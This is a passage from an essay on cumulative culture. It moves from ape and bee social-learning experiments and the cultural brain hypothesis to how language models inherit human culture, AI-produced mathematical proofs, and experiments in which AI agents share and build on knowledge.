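In the early twentieth century, several families raised chimpanzees, hoping they would learn to talk. None did, partly because of the shape of their vocal tracts, as *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees* explains. Later researchers tried sign language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised the infant chimpanzee Washoe and then four others, Moja, Pili, Tatu and Dar, among people who signed to them as parents sign to children. *Sign Language Studies with Chimpanzees in Sanctuary* reports that all five learned to sign, combined signs into phrases and used them in suitable contexts, much as children do. Home-raised apes also learn to point in answer to questions. One chimpanzee,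 Gua, pointed to her nose when asked where it was.

Apes raised by humans also become better imitators. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* (Subiaul, 2016) reviews an experiment in which people showed apes and children simple, familiar actions such as spinning an object. Apes not raised by humans failed to copy most of the actions. Human-raised apes copied a significant number, although children aged two and a half were almost twice as accurate. The human-raised apes did better than the children at two actions, brushing foam on the floor and wiping it with a squeegee, perhaps because they had more experience of such chores.

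Human-raised apes had much more trouble with unfamiliar actions. Two chimpanzees trained in imitation five days a week for several months still copied only about half of the actions that people showed them. Subiaul concludes that apes, however they were raised, are good at copying what they already know how to do but worse than children at copying new gestures and new ways of using tools. Lack of experience alone does not seem to explain this, since the human-raised apes had plenty of it.

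The evidence is less certain because few people have raised apes, and each did it differently. Leavens and colleagues point out that in one experiment two human-raised apes, Chantek and Erika, understood pointing about as well as children did, but the published average combined their scores with those of other apes.

Even so, Amundsen learned the essentials of Inuit life in two winters, while apes that spent years in human homes learned signs, pointing and some household skills. This is strong evidence that the species differ in what individuals can learn, whatever their surroundings. But it does not show which ability apes lack. They may be unable to copy a new movement accurately, or they may fail to copy it because they don't understand what it is for, as the technical reasoning theory would suggest.

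### Learning what nobody in the group could invent

Some researchers think that apes never copy techniques. In their view, an ape that watches another crack nuts learns that nuts and stones are interesting, then works out the technique for itself. If they are right, each ape is limited to techniques it could invent alone, and improvements can't accumulate.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They installed a machine that released food if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open while putting the ball in, and pushed the drawer back. About 75 balls lay nearby. The chimpanzees were keen enough that each group once broke off the lid to get at the peanuts, but in three months none worked out the proper method.

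The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Over 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 more chimpanzees learned the technique, all after seeing it at least nine times. Rachel needed only nine viewings, while Renate watched 406 times and never learned it. The order in which the chimpanzees learned also followed who had watched whom, so it is unlikely that they had just needed more time. The record of the first three months is incomplete because thieves stole recordings of hundreds of attempts, but a success would have been hard to miss.

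Bumblebees can also learn from each other a behaviour that they did not work out alone. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one to reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two colonies for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened one. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned both steps by foraging alongside a demonstrator, without receiving a reward for the first.

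These experiments weaken the claim that only humans can learn from others what they could not discover alone. They show that chimpanzees and bees can pass on a difficult technique once they have it. However, people invented both techniques and taught them to the first animals, so the results don't show that either animal would come up with such a technique, let alone improve it. Many chimpanzees also failed to learn the technique after watching it often, so one this hard might not survive many generations in a small group.

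Other animals also improve on what they inherit. Bridges and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of homing pigeons flew repeatedly from the same place, and researchers regularly replaced one bird with a newcomer. These pairs found efficient routes faster than pairs that stayed together or birds that flew alone. But there is a limit to how straight a route can get, and a single pigeon could in principle find the best one.

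In 2024 Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman proposed that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, not because it accumulates. Pigeons also accumulate improvements to a route, but only until it can hardly get better. People keep finding new things to do, and each invention can become part of others. The door hinge, for example, became part of the ship's rudder.

Grammar is perhaps the clearest open-ended system. Pinker estimates that a speaker with about ten choices for each word can form at least 10<sup>20</sup> sentences. He argues that people extend ideas in a similar way, using their understanding of space and force to think about time, ownership or causes. Children's mistakes, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", suggest that they do this for themselves.

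Calling human culture open-ended describes how it differs from animal culture but doesn't explain why. The most likely explanations are the abilities to set new goals, combine parts and see analogies, which are closer to reasoning than to copying. If Morgan and Feldman are right, the cultural school's emphasis on accurate copying leaves out an important part of what makes humans different.

### How brains and culture could drive each other upward

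A large brain needs a lot of energy, so it must provide enough benefit to make up for that energy use. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) used a simulation to study when accumulated knowledge would provide that benefit.

In the simulation, an animal's brain size limits how much useful knowledge it can hold. An animal with no knowledge has a 25% chance of dying before it can reproduce if its brain size is 50, and is certain to die before then if its brain size is 100. Knowledge lowers this risk, can help an animal have more offspring, and lets its group support more members. An animal that learns alone acquires, on average, a fixed share of what its brain can hold, while one that learns by copying acquires a fixed share of what the animal it copies knows.

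Suppose everyone learns alone and acquires 5 units of knowledge on average, and that copying someone preserves 90% of what they know. A newborn that copies its parent gets 4.5 units on average, less than it would have learned alone. Copying beats learning alone only if the individual being copied knows more than about 5.6 units, so it is of little use until some individuals know unusually much and learners can find them. This helps explain why so few species come to depend on copying.

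Once copying spreads, however, brains and culture can each cause the other to grow. A group can then hold more knowledge than any member could discover alone, which makes the benefits of a bigger brain outweigh its drawbacks. Bigger brains hold more knowledge, which supports larger groups, which in turn offer more to learn. Accurate copying matters a great deal because losses compound. If nobody adds anything new, copying at 90% accuracy leaves about 35% of the original knowledge after ten generations, while 99% accuracy leaves about 90%.

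Muthukrishna and colleagues ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, roughly the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. They called a culture cumulative if an average animal had less than a 0.1% chance of learning alone as much as its group typically knew. This happened only under narrow conditions:

- **Copying had to be very accurate.** Populations that began as solitary learners needed almost perfect copying. Those that already copied widely could manage with about 85% accuracy.
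- **The environment had to reward knowledge.** A little know-how had to bring enough food or safety to pay for a larger brain.
- **Ancestors had to be clever, but not too clever.** They had to discover things worth copying, but if they learned very well alone, copying seldom paid.
- **Reproduction had to be fairly equal.** If only the most knowledgeable had offspring, populations lost the variety they needed and often died out.

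The simulation shows that such a feedback could work but would rarely start. It is weaker evidence that the feedback happened in our ancestors. Simulated species that relied on copying had larger brains when they lived in larger groups, as primates do, but researchers already knew of that pattern and have other explanations for it. The model also doesn't settle the dispute between the two schools, because a bigger brain helps an animal learn alone as well as store what others know.

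Orangutans provide some evidence that the abilities to learn from others and to learn alone evolve together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested zoo animals and found that Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than Bornean ones. Opportunities to learn from others may have favoured brains that also learn better alone, although the two species may differ for other reasons.

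The simulation also produced large-brained animals that learned almost entirely alone. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, tested this prediction on octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, most of which live short, largely solitary lives. They searched 3,933 papers and collected data on 79 species. Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains for their body size than those in open water, as did species in shallower water compared with those in deeper water. Shallow seafloors usually offer more food and more varied life. Social species did not have larger brains for their body size than solitary ones.

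Basava and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and older theories about the demands of finding food predict the same pattern. But a large brain does not lead to culture by itself, as octopuses show. Many die after breeding once and give their young little or no care, so what an octopus learns is usually lost when it dies.

### Reasoning, language and cooperation

Pinker starts his explanation of the difference between species with traits that made intelligence unusually valuable to our ancestors, rather than with copying. He thinks walking upright had freed their grasping hands to make and carry tools, meat supplied energy for their brains and favoured those who could outwit prey, and living in groups let them share what they learned. Reasoning, language and cooperation then reinforced one another. Pinker finds octopus intelligence tantalising because octopuses also have grasping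 arms and large brains, but they don't live in groups, so they have nobody to share what they learn with.

Pinker's account resembles the cultural brain model, since both describe a feedback between what individuals can do and what they can share. They differ over whether knowledge that nobody could have discovered alone was a major cause of the evolution of larger brains. Pinker thinks larger brains can be explained without it, because reasoning, talk and cooperation are useful even to people who know only what a clever person could work out.

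The order of events could help decide between them. Human brains more than tripled in size over the last few million years. If culture began accumulating only late in that period, it can't have caused the earlier growth. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that the special human skills for social learning had not yet evolved in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago, because its brain developed more like a chimpanzee's and its groups show few signs of distinct cultures. Muthukrishna's team accepts that other pressures may have enlarged brains before culture became the main cause. But stone tools are nearly all that survives of such early cultures, so we can't tell how much people learned from one another at the time.

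The psychologist Heyes questions an assumption both accounts share, that humans evolved special mental skills for learning from others. She argues that many of these skills are "cognitive gadgets", which children learn from other people. Reading is a clear example, because writing is too recent for humans to have evolved an ability specifically for it. Heyes extends the idea to imitation, language and understanding other minds. She thinks babies inherit a friendly temperament, an interest in faces and voices, and a powerful general ability to learn, and then develop these skills through contact with other people. For example, a baby may learn to imitate partly because adults keep imitating the baby.

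Subiaul treats human-raised apes as a test of this idea, because if imitation is learned, apes with the right upbringing should imitate as well as children. Human-raised apes do not imitate that well, but they also lack the temperament, interests and learning ability that Heyes thinks babies inherit. Their failure is therefore evidence only against the view that upbringing explains everything.

Other evidence supports Heyes in part. Herrmann and colleagues cite a study in which young children kept track of locations the way apes do, while older children did it the way that was usual in their culture. Pinker, who believes in much more inborn structure than Heyes does, writes that in most times and places people have had exact numbers only for one and two, so people who can count to twenty are using a mental tool that earlier people invented.

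If Heyes is even partly right, tests of adults can't measure individual intelligence separately from culture. Franklin's sailors lacked Inuit knowledge, but they could read charts, count rations and plan a long march, and they had learned these ways of thinking from other people.

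## How much of human culture do language models inherit?

Franklin's sailors spent their childhoods and working lives learning the culture they took to the Arctic, and each learned only a small part of what people in Britain knew. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets its culture mostly from text. Developers first train it to predict mostly human-written text, a stage called pretraining, and then usually train it further on particular tasks.

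### How predicting text transfers culture

In pretraining, a program splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of *p*, the error is −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of 50% gives an error of 1 bit and 1% gives about 6.6 bits. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens to reduce the average error.

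Suppose a document describes how Netsilik women sewed boots, and a model must continue "the needle made holes narrower than the". A model that had learned only English grammar would spread probability over hundreds of nouns, while one that had also learned something about waterproof seams would favour "thread" and make a smaller error. Similarly, knowing about cooking helps to predict a recipe, knowing arithmetic helps to predict the end of a sum, and knowing manners helps to predict a letter of condolence. Training therefore transfers facts, methods, styles and norms together, without anyone labelling them.

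Language models inherit human culture unevenly. A proverb may appear in a million documents and a rare technique in two, so a model learns the proverb far better. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare models to "lossy JPEGs", compressed photographs that keep the general picture but lose detail. They expect models to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones.

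Developers of the leading models rarely publish how much text they use, but Alibaba reported training Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, a typical ratio for English, that is 27 trillion words. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 80 years encounters fewer than 900 million, so the training text amounts to about 30,000 lifetimes of language. It holds less than 30,000 lifetimes of knowledge, because some of it is repetitive and some was generated by other models.

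People also need much less language to learn from than language models do. A five-year-old who has heard 20,000 words a day has heard fewer than 40 million, and can already hold a conversation. Children have the advantage of being able to see what people are talking about, ask questions and try things out.

### No teacher and no apprenticeship

Unlike Fijian women, who choose whom to learn food taboos from, a language model doesn't choose its sources during pretraining. It is trained to predict the next word in every document, whether an expert or a crank wrote it. Developers make some of these choices by filtering out spam and including more of the text they consider good. The model also learns to tell writers apart, because an expert and a crank continue the same sentence differently. It can therefore imitate many kinds of people, and the wording of a request affects which kind it imitates.

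Pretraining also lacks apprenticeship. When Amundsen's men learned to make skin clothing, a Netsilik teacher could look at a bad seam and correct it. In pretraining, the model never sews anything, and its only correction is the next token. It also doesn't share a practice with the people it learns from. It only predicts how somebody described a seal hunt, whereas a young hunter stands on the ice with the others and goes hungry if they fail.

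People teach models more directly after pretraining. According to Farrell and colleagues, tens of thousands of workers rate models' answers, and further training makes the models more likely to give the kinds of answers that were rated highly. This passes on norms, such as what counts as polite or helpful. But the raters mostly judge finished answers and don't work alongside the model as a master does with an apprentice.

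### Are models more like libraries or minds?

Farrell, a political scientist, and Gopnik, a psychologist, wrote their paper with the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They argue that large models are "cultural and social technologies" rather than intelligent agents, and that they let people use information others have accumulated. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind, as writing and printing did, and regards language models as a new form of information retrieval.

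They call the models social technologies because markets and bureaucracies also condense what many people know. A price sums up a lot about what people want and what others can make, and a buyer can use it without understanding any of that. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on millions of earlier letters. A later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to think that large models are on their way to becoming self-motivated agents.

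In this view, people, unlike libraries and markets, can perceive a changing world, build models of it, revise those models when the evidence changes, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation", which is close to the lesson of Rogers' paradox. They accept that an artificial system could in principle have these abilities. But in March 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from having them, and that giving the same designs more data and computing power would not help.

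Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik had used an experiment to make a similar argument in 2023. They asked children, adults and language models to solve problems such as drawing a circle without a compass, given a choice of a ruler, a teapot and a stove. A ruler usually goes with a compass, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. The models were good at identifying which objects belong together, but generally worse than people at picking the teapot. The researchers concluded that models are good at imitating but poor at innovating, though they claimed in their title only that models could not "yet" do what children can.

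The cultural-technology view contains two claims. The first is that models get their abilities from human culture, which is hard to dispute given how they are trained. The second is that models are therefore not like minds, which does not follow. If Heyes is right that people learn even imitation and language from others, human minds also depend heavily on culture. Whether a model can innovate depends on how it uses what it has learned from human culture, and the evidence on that has changed a great deal since 2023.

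### From borrowing ideas to new constructions

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares human and AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*, which people have copied and taught for more than 2,000 years. Euclid's proofs presumably appeared many times in the models' training data, but the models were evidently not just reciting them. In their choice of which earlier results to cite, AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled human ones, and this held across different models. This shared style does not show that the models were original, and it gives some support to Farrell and colleagues' concern that large models could make culture more uniform.

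In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a much harder question by disproving the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a flat plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős's best arrangements came from a regular grid, which he described with a simple extension of the whole numbers. OpenAI explains that the model replaced that extension with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce more pairs at the right distance.

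*OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, published in Understanding AI, describes the proof as a clever use of existing ideas from several subfields, with no new technique. Quanta Magazine calls it innovative for bringing in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and notes that people substantially improved on it within weeks. Both descriptions can be true, and the result fits the cultural-technology view fairly well, because Farrell and colleagues expected that large models might reveal connections no single person had noticed.

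### Learning from results

Pretraining rewards a model for matching what somebody wrote, even if the writer was wrong, while reinforcement learning rewards it for results. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This works for sums with known answers, software that has to pass tests, and proofs that a computer can check. The model doesn't need a human solution to copy, so it can find a method that nobody has written down.

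The process resembles Saral and colleagues' experiment, in which people tried different slider settings and kept those that worked, except that a model can make millions of attempts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a fairly pure case of this kind of learning. It took a pretrained model and rewarded it mainly for correct answers, without first showing it examples of worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, and it began to write longer solutions and recheck its work. But the model had already been trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, which included mathematics.

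Later that year, Yang Yue and colleagues argued that this kind of training mostly makes models more reliable at what they could already do. When models had hundreds of attempts at each problem, those without the extra training solved at least as many problems as those with it.

For long problems, however, reliability can determine whether a model succeeds. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the chance for each step to 90%, it will succeed about once in eight. Before that training, the model could not in practice complete the proof, even if it was capable of every step.

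This method is much weaker where nobody can write a program to check the answer. A computer can confirm a proof in minutes, but it can't determine whether a marriage custom is wise or a novel is good. For questions like these, models still depend mainly on human writing and human ratings.

### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers written by an internal model, on 372 groups of problems. The papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known problems in theoretical computer science.

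A unique game is a puzzle with many unknowns, each taking a value from a fixed set. Each rule links two unknowns, so that choosing a value for one leaves only one value of the other that satisfies the rule. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, because you can guess one value and work out the rest. If only 99% of them can hold, a single broken rule can make every value you work out after it wrong. The unique games conjecture implies that, with enough possible values, no fast method can distinguish such a puzzle from one in which at most 1% of the rules can hold. (This assumes, as most experts do, that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check.) For many practical problems, beating the standard approximate methods even slightly would then be just as hard.

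In 2018 Dor Minzer, Muli Safra and Subhash Khot, who proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, showed that it is hard to distinguish puzzles in which about half the rules can hold from those in which almost none can. *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes this result as perhaps halfway to a proof. Boaz Barak, who had been one of the conjecture's most vocal doubters, told Quanta Magazine (2018) that the result was very strong evidence for it.

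Proofs of this kind translate a problem that is known to be hard into a unique game. They replace each answer to the original problem with a long coded table, and the game's rules check small parts of the table. Correct tables should pass nearly every check, and tables that don't correspond to any answer should fail nearly every one.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) traces how the AI proof achieves this. The proof keeps the checks simple but introduces a new code and changes the noise, which is a set of random changes. The new noise almost never alters what a correct table decodes to, but it disrupts all except the simplest patterns that a false table could use to pass the checks. Khot, Minzer and Safra's theorem can deal with those simplest patterns. Barak and two colleagues tried to solve the same problem in 2018 with more complicated checks, but could not fit them into the rest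 of a proof.

| Part of the proof | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A hard problem about linear equations to start from | Earlier human work |
| A way to widen a small gap between good and bad puzzles by repetition | Earlier human work |
| The theorem that limits how false tables can pass | Khot, Minzer and Safra |
| Tables arranged so that they need no extra consistency check | New combination of two human constructions |
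| The code and its noise | New |

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, also judged the code to be completely new. In messages her husband published (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*), she calls it bizarre and unlike the codes experts usually use. She complains that the paper mentions a lot of earlier work without explaining why it applies.

An obscure predecessor could still turn up, because Moshkovitz was giving a first reaction and Xie relied on AI readers to search the literature. Xie found several papers in the release that use ideas close to earlier work without citing it. In one case, the published summary of the model's reasoning cites a predecessor six times, but the finished paper omits it. Still, an expert's reaction and a literature search both pointed to the same part of the proof as new.

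### How original was it?

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the model's results came from a single prompt to a single agent rather than from a large organisation of agents. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

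The complexity theorist Bill Gasarch had thought in January 2026 that a proof of the conjecture was 10 to 20 years away. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he still describes AI as combining known ideas, and thinks that current language models probably can't come up with new ones. The new code is evidence against this, unless ideas that build on older ones don't count as new. That standard would also exclude the ship's rudder, which combined the steering oar with the door hinge.

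A more reasonable standard is the size of the new ideas. Xie examined 38 of the 372 groups of problems and found many new devices inside proofs, but no new theory of the kind that has reorganised whole fields of mathematics. Many of the proofs apply an established theorem where nobody seems to have used it before. For example, the model used a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to settle a famous question about an infinite group. The lack of a major new theory puts a limit on the model's originality, but it doesn't show that the model only imitates, since most human mathematicians don't found new fields either.

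Farrell and colleagues also expect a mind to set new goals. People posed the famous problems in the release, so the model was mostly working towards human goals. However, Xie notes that the Unique Games Conjecture came up as a step in the model's work on a different question about approximation. The model therefore set itself a very ambitious intermediate goal within a task people had chosen.

The proof still depended on inherited mathematics, because the new code would have been useless without Khot, Minzer and Safra's theorem. People might also soon have completed the proof themselves. *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when rumours of the AI proof spread. Moshkovitz suspects that a more natural proof exists. By Merton's standards, the discovery was probably close to inevitable.

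In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, Turturean (2026) describes having copies of an unreleased Anthropic model search for existing ideas, propose new ones, and combine and test them.

The 2023 view that models innovate poorly is therefore out of date, at least for mathematics. Mathematics suits them unusually well because people have written most of it down, computers can check the answers, and nobody has to wait for an experiment. These results are weaker evidence about fields where progress depends on new measurements.

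### What writing leaves out

People write down only part of what they know. The skilled Hadza bow makers could not fully explain their bows, and much of what foragers know gets into print only if a visitor takes notes. Writers also skip what every reader already knows, and scientists publish fewer of their failures than of their successes. Even written accounts of well-documented crafts have gaps, as Thwaites found when he tried to smelt iron.

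Some of this is recoverable from other sources, and the prospects depend on what is missing:

- **Video** can show the order of movements, such as how a seamstress makes a double stitch. It doesn't show how hard she pulls the thread, and people film some activities far more than others.
- **Sensors** can record force, temperature and chemicals. A chemical sensor might replace the hunter's nose at a seal's breathing hole, but somebody would first have to collect examples from holes with and without seals.
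- **Software tools** let a model run a program and see whether it works. In programming, this gives it much the same feedback as a human programmer gets.
- **Practice** with a robot could recover skills that nobody has recorded, as the weavers in Tonga did when they reconstructed a lost technique from a museum piece. It takes materials and time, and some mistakes are slow to show. A robot cook who tasted manioc for bitterness would miss the same small doses of cyanide that people do.

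Models can therefore recover the most in digital work, where the tools and feedback are already on a computer, and less in crafts and laboratory work, where much of the skill is tacit knowledge that people haven't written down. A practice can't be recovered if it disappeared before anyone recorded it and left nothing to study.

### Starting with what explorers lacked

Even with these gaps, a new model starts with far more knowledge than any person could learn. If the manual of Inuit technology that Boyd imagined ran to 5,000 pages of 400 words, it would be less than a ten-millionth as long as the text Alibaba trained Qwen3 on. Nobody has written the full manual, but anthropologists have published much of what it would contain.

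With a present-day language model on the *Erebus*, Franklin's men could have learned how seals use their breathing holes and why stored food was making them ill, which no doctor knew in 1845. Burke and Wills could have learned from one about the harmful enzyme in nardoo. The model could not have sewn parkas or stood for hours over a hole in the ice for Franklin's men. They could have used it to find out which skills they needed, but they would still have had to learn those skills by practice.

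Inheriting knowledge this way also greatly reduces the burden of knowledge that Jones described. OpenAI began training the model behind its October results on 28 August 2026, and by 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The model did not need decades of schooling, although its developers could draw on years of work on earlier models.

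This inheritance makes AI a poor test of the dispute between the cognitive and cultural niches. Franklin's men had ordinary intelligence but lacked local knowledge. To test the opposite case, we would need a mind of extraordinary intelligence that had inherited almost nothing. A language model has inherited a large part of what people have written, so when it succeeds where people have failed, we can't tell how well its intelligence would do alone.

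## Can AI systems build up a culture of their own?

A language model gets its culture from people, but AI agents could also learn from one another. This would count as cumulative culture only if agents kept what they learned, passed it on and improved it, until later agents could do things that earlier ones could not. They would also have to do this without new human input, because otherwise the improvement might come from people.

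AI agents can form shared habits without human culture. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) describes populations of neural networks that develop conventions for communicating without being trained on human language. But a convention can spread without improving anything. Most agents also can't change the model they run on, so experiments usually give them somewhere outside the model to store what they learn.

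### Notes that outlive their writers

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which AI agents can starve. Twenty agents, all running on the same language model, start on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. They look for food, can have offspring, and live for at most 100 time steps. They can also leave written notes for others to read and edit.

The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. In the main version food was scarce, and agents saw only the present moment and a short reminder they had written to themselves one step earlier. Results for six of the versions were:

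| Version | Average time the population lasted (steps) | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents remember 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents remember 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Instructions give no motivation | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents can write notes but not read them | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Another AI model then traced which notes drew on earlier ones. The longest chain averaged 175 links in the main version and 102 with plentiful food. In one run, records of first meetings led to ideas for joint projects and then to a detailed plan for sharing energy. The researchers conclude that culture accumulates only if populations survive long enough, agents have to rely on shared notes more than on their own memories, and the notes stay readable.

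However, populations in the main version lasted four times as long as those with plentiful food, so they had more time to build long chains. The populations that lasted longest could not read notes, so the experiment provides no evidence that the notes helped agents survive. It also did not test whether later agents could do anything that earlier ones could not.

Having many AI agents is not enough to build a culture without a shared memory. Moltbook is a large social network for AI agents, but according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), no agent kept its influence for long and no stable consensus formed. By contrast, Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, found that just three agents could maintain and develop a set of texts. The agents remembered nothing between turns, and their shared store steadily decayed unless they rewrote it.

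The underlying model also affects what agents pass on. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game about giving to others for ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those running on GPT-4o.

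### Later agents that can do more

The video game Minecraft offers a clearer test, because players need better tools to reach later parts of the game. *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ran groups of three agents for 30 game days. Each agent played in its own copy of the same world and started with no stored knowledge. Each dawn, it reviewed the previous day and shared general lessons and short programs for useful tasks, but kept the record of its own journey private. The system merged similar lessons every two days and left the programs unchanged.

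Groups running on each of four language models obtained obsidian, a material from late in the game, and groups on three of the models reached an underworld called the Nether. Two earlier agent designs did neither. The researchers then gave one group's knowledge to a new group running on a different model, and the new group survived and explored much better as a result.

This comes close to meeting the definition, since the new agents benefited from what others had learned and nobody helped during the game. But people have written a great deal about Minecraft, so the agents may partly have been learning to apply information already in their models' training data. The main comparison was also with agents that had no lasting memory, so it doesn't separate the benefit of sharing from that of remembering. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives better evidence on sharing, reporting that coding agents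 that redesign themselves did better when they shared experience than when they evolved in separate branches. The agents that shared also needed an average of 1.4 attempts to repair faults in their design, compared with 5 for those that did not.

Agents have also produced results that were new to people. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where agents belonging to different people work on open mathematical problems. A program scores each solution, and agents can study and discuss the best ones so far. The site opened in March 2026, and by May agents had set records on 11 problems.

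One of these problems is to find how many equal balls can touch a central ball without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions, but nobody knows it for 11 dimensions, where the record was 593. One agent posted an arrangement of 594 balls that overlapped slightly, and others reduced the overlap. An agent called KawaiiCorgi then found a faster way to shrink it, and noticed that the numbers describing the arrangement were close to whole numbers. Rounding them gave an exact solution. The researchers had agents extend the method, which raised the record to 604.

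Here later agents clearly finished what earlier ones could not. But people chose the problems, repaired the scoring programs when agents exposed flaws, and directed the last steps. The agents' owners can also stay anonymous, so nobody knows how much they helped.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes six AI agents that, once started, did research without human involvement. The agents used models from three companies and had no internet access. They chose research directions, ran experiments and published papers for one another to read. When given the questions from three recent papers about AI, they recovered an average of 62.7% of the original findings, compared with 15.4% for a system in which a lead agent delegated the work.

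The agents did worst on findings that had to build on earlier ones, which is a serious weakness if they are to develop a cumulative culture. For example, they found signs that a program was planning ahead in a puzzle game, but missed that it planned from both ends of the problem.

### Small models that check one another

In these experiments the agents' models stayed the same while their stored knowledge grew. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes a system called POLIS in which the models changed too. It used four small models, each with one to four billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each model tried to solve practice problems. A solution was kept only if all the other models accepted it, and the ones they rated clearest went into a shared store. Once the store held 1,024 solutions, the models trained on them and the cycle repeated.

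The models' average scores on three mathematics tests and one science test rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points. Models can also improve by training on their own solutions, and the gain over the best method of that kind was 2.9 to 6.5 points. That gain is a better measure of what the models learned from each other.

Checking contributed the most to the improvement. The four models averaged 41.5% at the start and 54.8% after the full process. Without the checks, they finished at 37.8%, lower than where they started, presumably because they were learning one another's mistakes.

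### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest practical case is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The company divided its agents into groups whose members could send each other messages. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

According to OpenAI, its staff also moved results between groups. Nearly 100 agents solved the related Euler problem in about 50 hours. The company then switched agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later it used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the best insights from each group, and wrote them into new instructions that guided the group that succeeded. Partway through, it moved the agents to a newer version of the model.

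The agents found the proof after about 88 hours, during which they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of text. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so most of the text was probably the agents' own working rather than conversation. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

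Agents in this run built on other agents' results, but people decided which results to share and with whom, so the agents were not running a culture on their own. OpenAI's account doesn't explain how agents within the large group decided what to share or which claims to trust. Without a comparison with fewer agents using the same computing power, we can't tell how much the agents gained by exchanging ideas and how much by making thousands of attempts at once.

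### Lost variety and shared mistakes

A culture that learns only from its own output can decay. When models train on text that earlier models wrote, rare words and ideas tend to disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose a phrase appears in one passage out of 50,000, and each new model learns only from 50,000 passages by the previous one. Even if every model uses the phrase as often as it appeared in training, there is a 37% chance that the next set of passages will lack it. The chance that it will disappear within ten generations is 84%, and once it is gone, no later model can learn it.

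In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this with two language models over ten generations. Rare forms disappeared first. A measure of how consistently sentence structure matched meaning rose for three generations, to 0.47, then fell to 0.31. The models at first made language more regular, much as the chains of volunteers turned scattered points into a straight line, but eventually lost structure that readers need. Keeping the 70% of passages that best conveyed their meaning prevented this loss, but keeping a random 70% did not.

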